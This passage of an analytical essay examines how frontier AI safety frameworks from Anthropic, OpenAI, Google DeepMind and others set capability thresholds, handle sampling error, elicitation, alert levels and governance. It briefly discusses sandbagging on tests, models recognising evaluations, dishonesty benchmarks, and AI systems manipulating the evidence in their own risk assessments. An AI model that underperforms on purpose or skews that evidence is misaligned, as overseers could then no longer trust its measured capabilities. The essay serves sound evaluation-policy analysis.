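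Readers who disagree with the developer can use their own assumptions. If there is a 17% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, safeguards are worth adding when missing it would be more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. A reader who thinks it would be only three times as bad can see that they disagree with the developer about how bad the two errors are relative to each other, not about the test.

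### Does a number suggest too much precision?

People often object that a figure such as 17% makes a rough judgement look scientific. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this objection on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. If numbers made weak evidence look strong, people who saw them should have been more willing to act.

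In one group of 199 officials, average support for a hostage rescue was 5.3 out of 7 when the chances were given in words and 4.5 when they were given in numbers. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for information. In another group of 208, the format made no significant difference to support overall. Part of the effect may come from how people read the words. The researchers replaced "likely" with 65%, but Wintle and colleagues' participants took it to mean about 75%, so officials who saw the words may have assumed better odds than those who saw the numbers.

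In the same research, officials who estimated probabilities as percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave too many extreme answers. The better half of the estimators showed no significant difference. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence in a study of 1,894 officials.

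A developer can also reduce false precision by rounding and by showing how the answer depends on the assumptions. In the statement above, both 6% and 17% are over the 5% cut-off, so the decision is the same whichever is right. If the range had included the cut-off, the developer should have said so and explained its decision.

When experts disagree, their separate estimates are more informative than an average. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama asked why they differed, and learned that the deputy director had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the agency's mistakes about Iraq. If both had just said "probably", their answers would have hidden the disagreement.

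### Could the details help an attacker?

Some details of a danger test are hazardous to publish. An attacker would learn what the model is good at from a description of task 10, and how to use it from the prompt that got the best score. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them for testing later models.

But the model statement contains none of this. To recalculate the interval, readers need the number of successes on each task, not a description of the tasks. A developer can likewise report that a better set-up raised the score by ten points without describing the set-up.

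Publishing even the counts could be risky if the public already knows what the suite contains, because a high score on one task would then point to a specific ability. In that case the developer could publish only the average and the interval, and give the rest to an outside reviewer who can say publicly whether the evidence supports the verdict. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey shows why outside review is worthwhile, because readers of the published total couldn't have noticed the miscounted answer.

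## What frontier safety frameworks require

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their capability thresholds mostly in words and leave the company to judge whether a model has crossed them. None of them requires a statement like the one for the ten-task example. They differ more in how they handle doubt.

On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, as current. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is also still current, though OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier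 Safety Framework, which came out in April 2026 and was still the newest in late September.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a score define the threshold? | No | No, but preset scores on automated tests suggest when a model may have crossed it | No |
| Who must show what? | Developers should make a "strong argument" for safety once a model crosses a threshold | OpenAI has treated some models it couldn't clear as over the threshold | Google assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it |
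| Is there a safety buffer? | No | "Appropriate safety margins", with no size given | An alert threshold below each critical level |
| What elicitation is required? | No set procedure | Strongest settings, few refusals, best available agent software | Covered in its safety reports |
| Is there a required interval, sample size or error rate? | No | No | None that Rijo mentions |
| When does testing recur? | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much stronger models | At each major deployment | At scheduled assessments |
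| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | Google, through internal governance |
| What does the company publish? | Risk reports and system cards, with some redactions | Scope of testing, results and reasons for deployment | Safety reports on its models |

### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not tie its thresholds to particular tests because the company can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some of its definitions contain numbers, but these describe the danger itself, not a test result. The three companies' definitions of the threshold for automated AI research differ considerably.

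| Company | AI could replace researchers | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal rate |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Any team working on improving AI, at about the same cost | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

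In each case, meeting either condition is enough. If automation tripled the rate of progress, Anthropic could consider its threshold crossed, while OpenAI's condition on speed would be far from met. Google gives no multiple, so nobody outside the company can say whether tripling would meet its condition. These differences are much larger than the sampling error in most of the tests described earlier.

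Anthropic's threshold also covers progress that the company expects but hasn't yet seen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

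The biological thresholds are vague in a different way. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Evaluators can't choose a sensible cut-off score until someone decides what share of novices the model must enable.

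Meta's February 2025 framework defines its thresholds by outcomes, based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular catastrophic scenario. This focuses on real harm, but it makes the verdict depend on what else is available, so a model could stay below the threshold because a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

### Scores as warning signs

OpenAI makes more use of scores than Anthropic does. It first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the High level and recommend nothing further. If a score does reach its threshold, or if the group wants more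 evidence, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. The final determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

So a low score can clear a model, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. That makes sense if the tests cover basic skills that any dangerous model would need. But a low score may also come from few tasks or weak elicitation.

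Suppose OpenAI used the ten tasks in the example and set the indicative threshold at the danger level, a 30% success rate. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would score below the threshold roughly half the time, and the group could then clear it. To reduce that chance to 5%, OpenAI would need to set the threshold about 16 points below the danger level, the buffer calculated earlier. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how large this buffer should be.

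xAI has gone furthest in fixing numbers. Its framework of August 2025 allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. This is a test of safeguards, not of capability, but the same statistics apply. If a model answered 4 of 100 such queries, its score would meet the limit, although the exact 95% upper bound on its true rate would be about 9%. To show at the 5% standard that the true rate was below 1 in 20, the model could answer at most one of the 100. A numerical limit without a rule for sampling error is therefore less strict than it looks.

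The limit can also be lenient. The same framework required the model to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark of lying under pressure. Anyone can check whether a model meets that limit, but meeting it is not very reassuring about the model's honesty.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

Most frameworks share an intention to test models at full strength, so that evaluations don't underestimate them. METR lists this among the frameworks' common elements. OpenAI's version is the most specific of the three. Its evaluations should approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. To do this, OpenAI uses the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best agent software available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also consider the further training an attacker could do.

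OpenAI then says that it regards any one-time elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, which agrees with the elicitation experiments described earlier. But Stein-Perlman objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities", since a lower bound can't rule out a dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman proposes adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation. The Preparedness Framework doesn't mention such a buffer.

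OpenAI has a stronger rule for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The rule is that OpenAI should either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. This is close to what Stein-Perlman wants, but OpenAI applies it only to sandbagging. In the ten-task example, adding ten points for untried prompts and tools would change the score as much as adding ten for suspected sandbagging, so it isn't clear why only sandbagging should need a cautious estimate.

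The newer Frontier Governance Framework does mention "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. But OpenAI describes this as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", not as a rule, and it doesn't define what ruling out requires.

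### Google's early-warning levels

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment.

Version 3.1 also added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. Google applies safeguards in proportion to the harm. This is closer to the expected-cost rule than using a single threshold, because a cheap safeguard can start at a lower level of danger than an expensive one.

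Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro shows how an alert works. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set, but it solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set end to end. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

That was a reasonable use of two small sets of tasks. The model solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, which is good evidence that the set had become too easy to show the model's limits. If the challenges were independent and the model tried each one once, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate would be about 66%. Under the same assumptions, failing all 13 newer challenges gives an upper bound of about 21%. That rules out a success rate of one in two, but not one in six. If an attacker needs only an occasional success, the second result is weak reassurance, and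 the alert is the more important finding.

An alert threshold has to allow for both measurement error and progress between tests. Rijo describes Google's alert thresholds as "marginally below" the critical levels, which may not be low enough. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as The Information reported for software tasks, they roughly triple in six months. If a developer tests every six months and considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous, its alert threshold would have to be about 13 hours to give warning before models reach 40 hours. If the measured horizon could also be half the true one, the threshold would have to be about 6 hours.

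By October 2026 Google's reporting had grown much longer. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses each kind of misuse separately and includes threat models, outside testing and verdicts on the critical levels. For biological and similar weapons, it also covers the tracked level and the possibility that the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. On AI research, Google found that AI was automating some parts while people remained involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Google based this finding on several kinds of evidence, and no small set of tasks could have established it.

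### When to test again

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also commits to a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to produce the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This is a long delay if the model is already speeding up Anthropic's own work.

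OpenAI ties testing to deployment instead. Its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, agents that are a substantial advance even if OpenAI uses them only internally, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

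Stein-Perlman questions the emphasis on finishing tests before release. OpenAI has rushed evaluations to avoid delaying a launch, and Stein-Perlman would prefer a safety buffer to a full set of hurried tests. With a large enough buffer, the company could release a model clearly below the threshold and do some of the testing afterwards. This is sensible for a model the company can withdraw, but much less so for one whose weights it publishes.

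### Who decides, and who can check

At all three companies, people who work for the company make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too.

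At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee provides oversight. Neither company has a default verdict for when these people disagree. A simple default would be to treat the model as over the threshold until they agree that it isn't.

Anthropic gives staff more chance to object than a small committee would. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report possible violations anonymously. It also plans to seek outside reviews, but it has to complete one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it or if a report on a "highly capable" model omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The November announcement was based on expected future models, so it's unclear whether it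 makes an outside review compulsory for any current model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe misalignment that is both hidden and present across many situations. It supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four could justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if the evidence for each is independent, but they would add less if they shared a mistaken assumption. Because the report gives these likelihoods only in words, outside readers can't check how Anthropic combined the claims.

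Anthropic also recognises that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they could manipulate the evidence. Its policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for that situation. A larger sample wouldn't help if the model under test had influenced all of it.

### What the law adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the most detailed expectations for testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to make their evaluations valid for the conditions tested, relevant to conditions outside the test, and reproducible. They also agree to elicit their models' capabilities as well as realistic attackers could.

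For a developer with few tasks, the Code's most important requirement is to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, the track record of similar assessments and improvements to the model after testing, but the Code doesn't set its size. The requirement probably explains why OpenAI's 2026 document mentions safety margins and its 2025 framework didn't.

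California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models, and they may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set a threshold, a sample size or an error rate. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows the same approach but requires developers to report safety incidents sooner.

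Requiring developers by law to follow their own frameworks may discourage the precision that would make those frameworks useful. If a developer promised to keep the chance of missing a dangerous capability below 5%, a regulator could check whether it had done so, but a promise to use appropriate margins is much harder to break. OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents for legal compliance, so many of their more ambitious plans remain voluntary.

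OpenAI's two documents also define severe harm very differently. The voluntary framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the wording of the highest levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons barely differs between the two documents. A less capable model could probably cause the much smaller harm, so one would expect at least some of the legal thresholds to be lower.

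### Pooling, stopping rules and error costs

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework mentions partial pooling, sequential testing or an explicit figure for how many times worse one type of error is than the other, and neither does Rijo's account of Google's framework. Each framework contains something related to at least one of these, but usually without the statistical version's protection.

OpenAI and Google pool results across versions of a model. OpenAI generally requires no extra safety measures for a model it has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled from one below the High level, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Google counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same original training run. In statistical terms, this is close to complete pooling. It saves a lot of testing and is probably safe for a compressed copy. But further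 training can add abilities that the developer may have no reason to suspect until it runs the tests.

OpenAI's deep dives resemble a second look in a sequential test, but without a limit on the total error. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing the automated tests and, if it fails them, a 5% chance of passing the deep dive. If OpenAI orders deep dives only for models that fail the automated tests, and then relies on the deep dive's result, it has an almost 10% chance of clearing the model. Deep dives usually provide better evidence than automated tests, so OpenAI may be right to give them more weight, but it should still include the chance of passing the automated tests in the total error.

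The Preparedness Framework comes closest to discussing error rates when it calls for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. OpenAI gives no target for either. The table below shows why it can be hard to achieve both with ten independent tasks, each tried once. As in earlier calculations, a dangerous model has a 30% chance of succeeding at each task and a safe one has a 5% chance.

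| The alarm goes off after | Recall | Precision if half of models are dangerous | Precision if one in ten is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more successes | 97% | 71% | 21% |
| Two or more successes | 85% | 91% | 52% |

Neither rule achieves both when dangerous models are rare. The developer has to build more tasks or decide which kind of error to accept, and the framework gives no guidance on the choice.

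The frameworks recognise that false alarms and missed capabilities both do harm. Anthropic's risk reports have to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. But neither company says how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed capability, so readers can't tell whether a verdict reflects the evidence or a change in how much risk the company would accept.

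### Fixed rules or judgement

The main argument for a fixed numerical rule is that the company has to choose it before knowing which models will fail, which makes an alarming result harder to explain away. Outsiders can also check whether the company followed it. Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI's leadership to do whatever it wanted under the Preparedness Framework, because neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board would successfully object. OpenAI's leadership can choose caution, as it did when it acted early on Astra and made large sacrifices based on preliminary results. But the framework didn't clearly require that action, and other leaders might have decided differently.

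In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but version 2 was still current when it announced that Astra had reached that level. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework for this.

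The case for judgement is that fixed tests become outdated quickly. A score chosen for one set of tasks means little once models have solved most of them, and a rule can't account for a flaw that evaluators discover afterwards. Anthropic's experience with its AI-research tasks supports this. It is also hard to write a formula in advance that properly weighs other evidence, such as expert testing and staff experience.

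However, this is mainly an argument against fixing the tests. A company can let its experts choose the tests and interpret the results, and still commit in advance to adding safeguards unless the experts put the probability of danger below 5%. The experts could misjudge the probability, or adjust it to get the answer they want. But they would have to state a number, which outsiders could compare with the published evidence and, over several models, with what those models turned out to be able to do.
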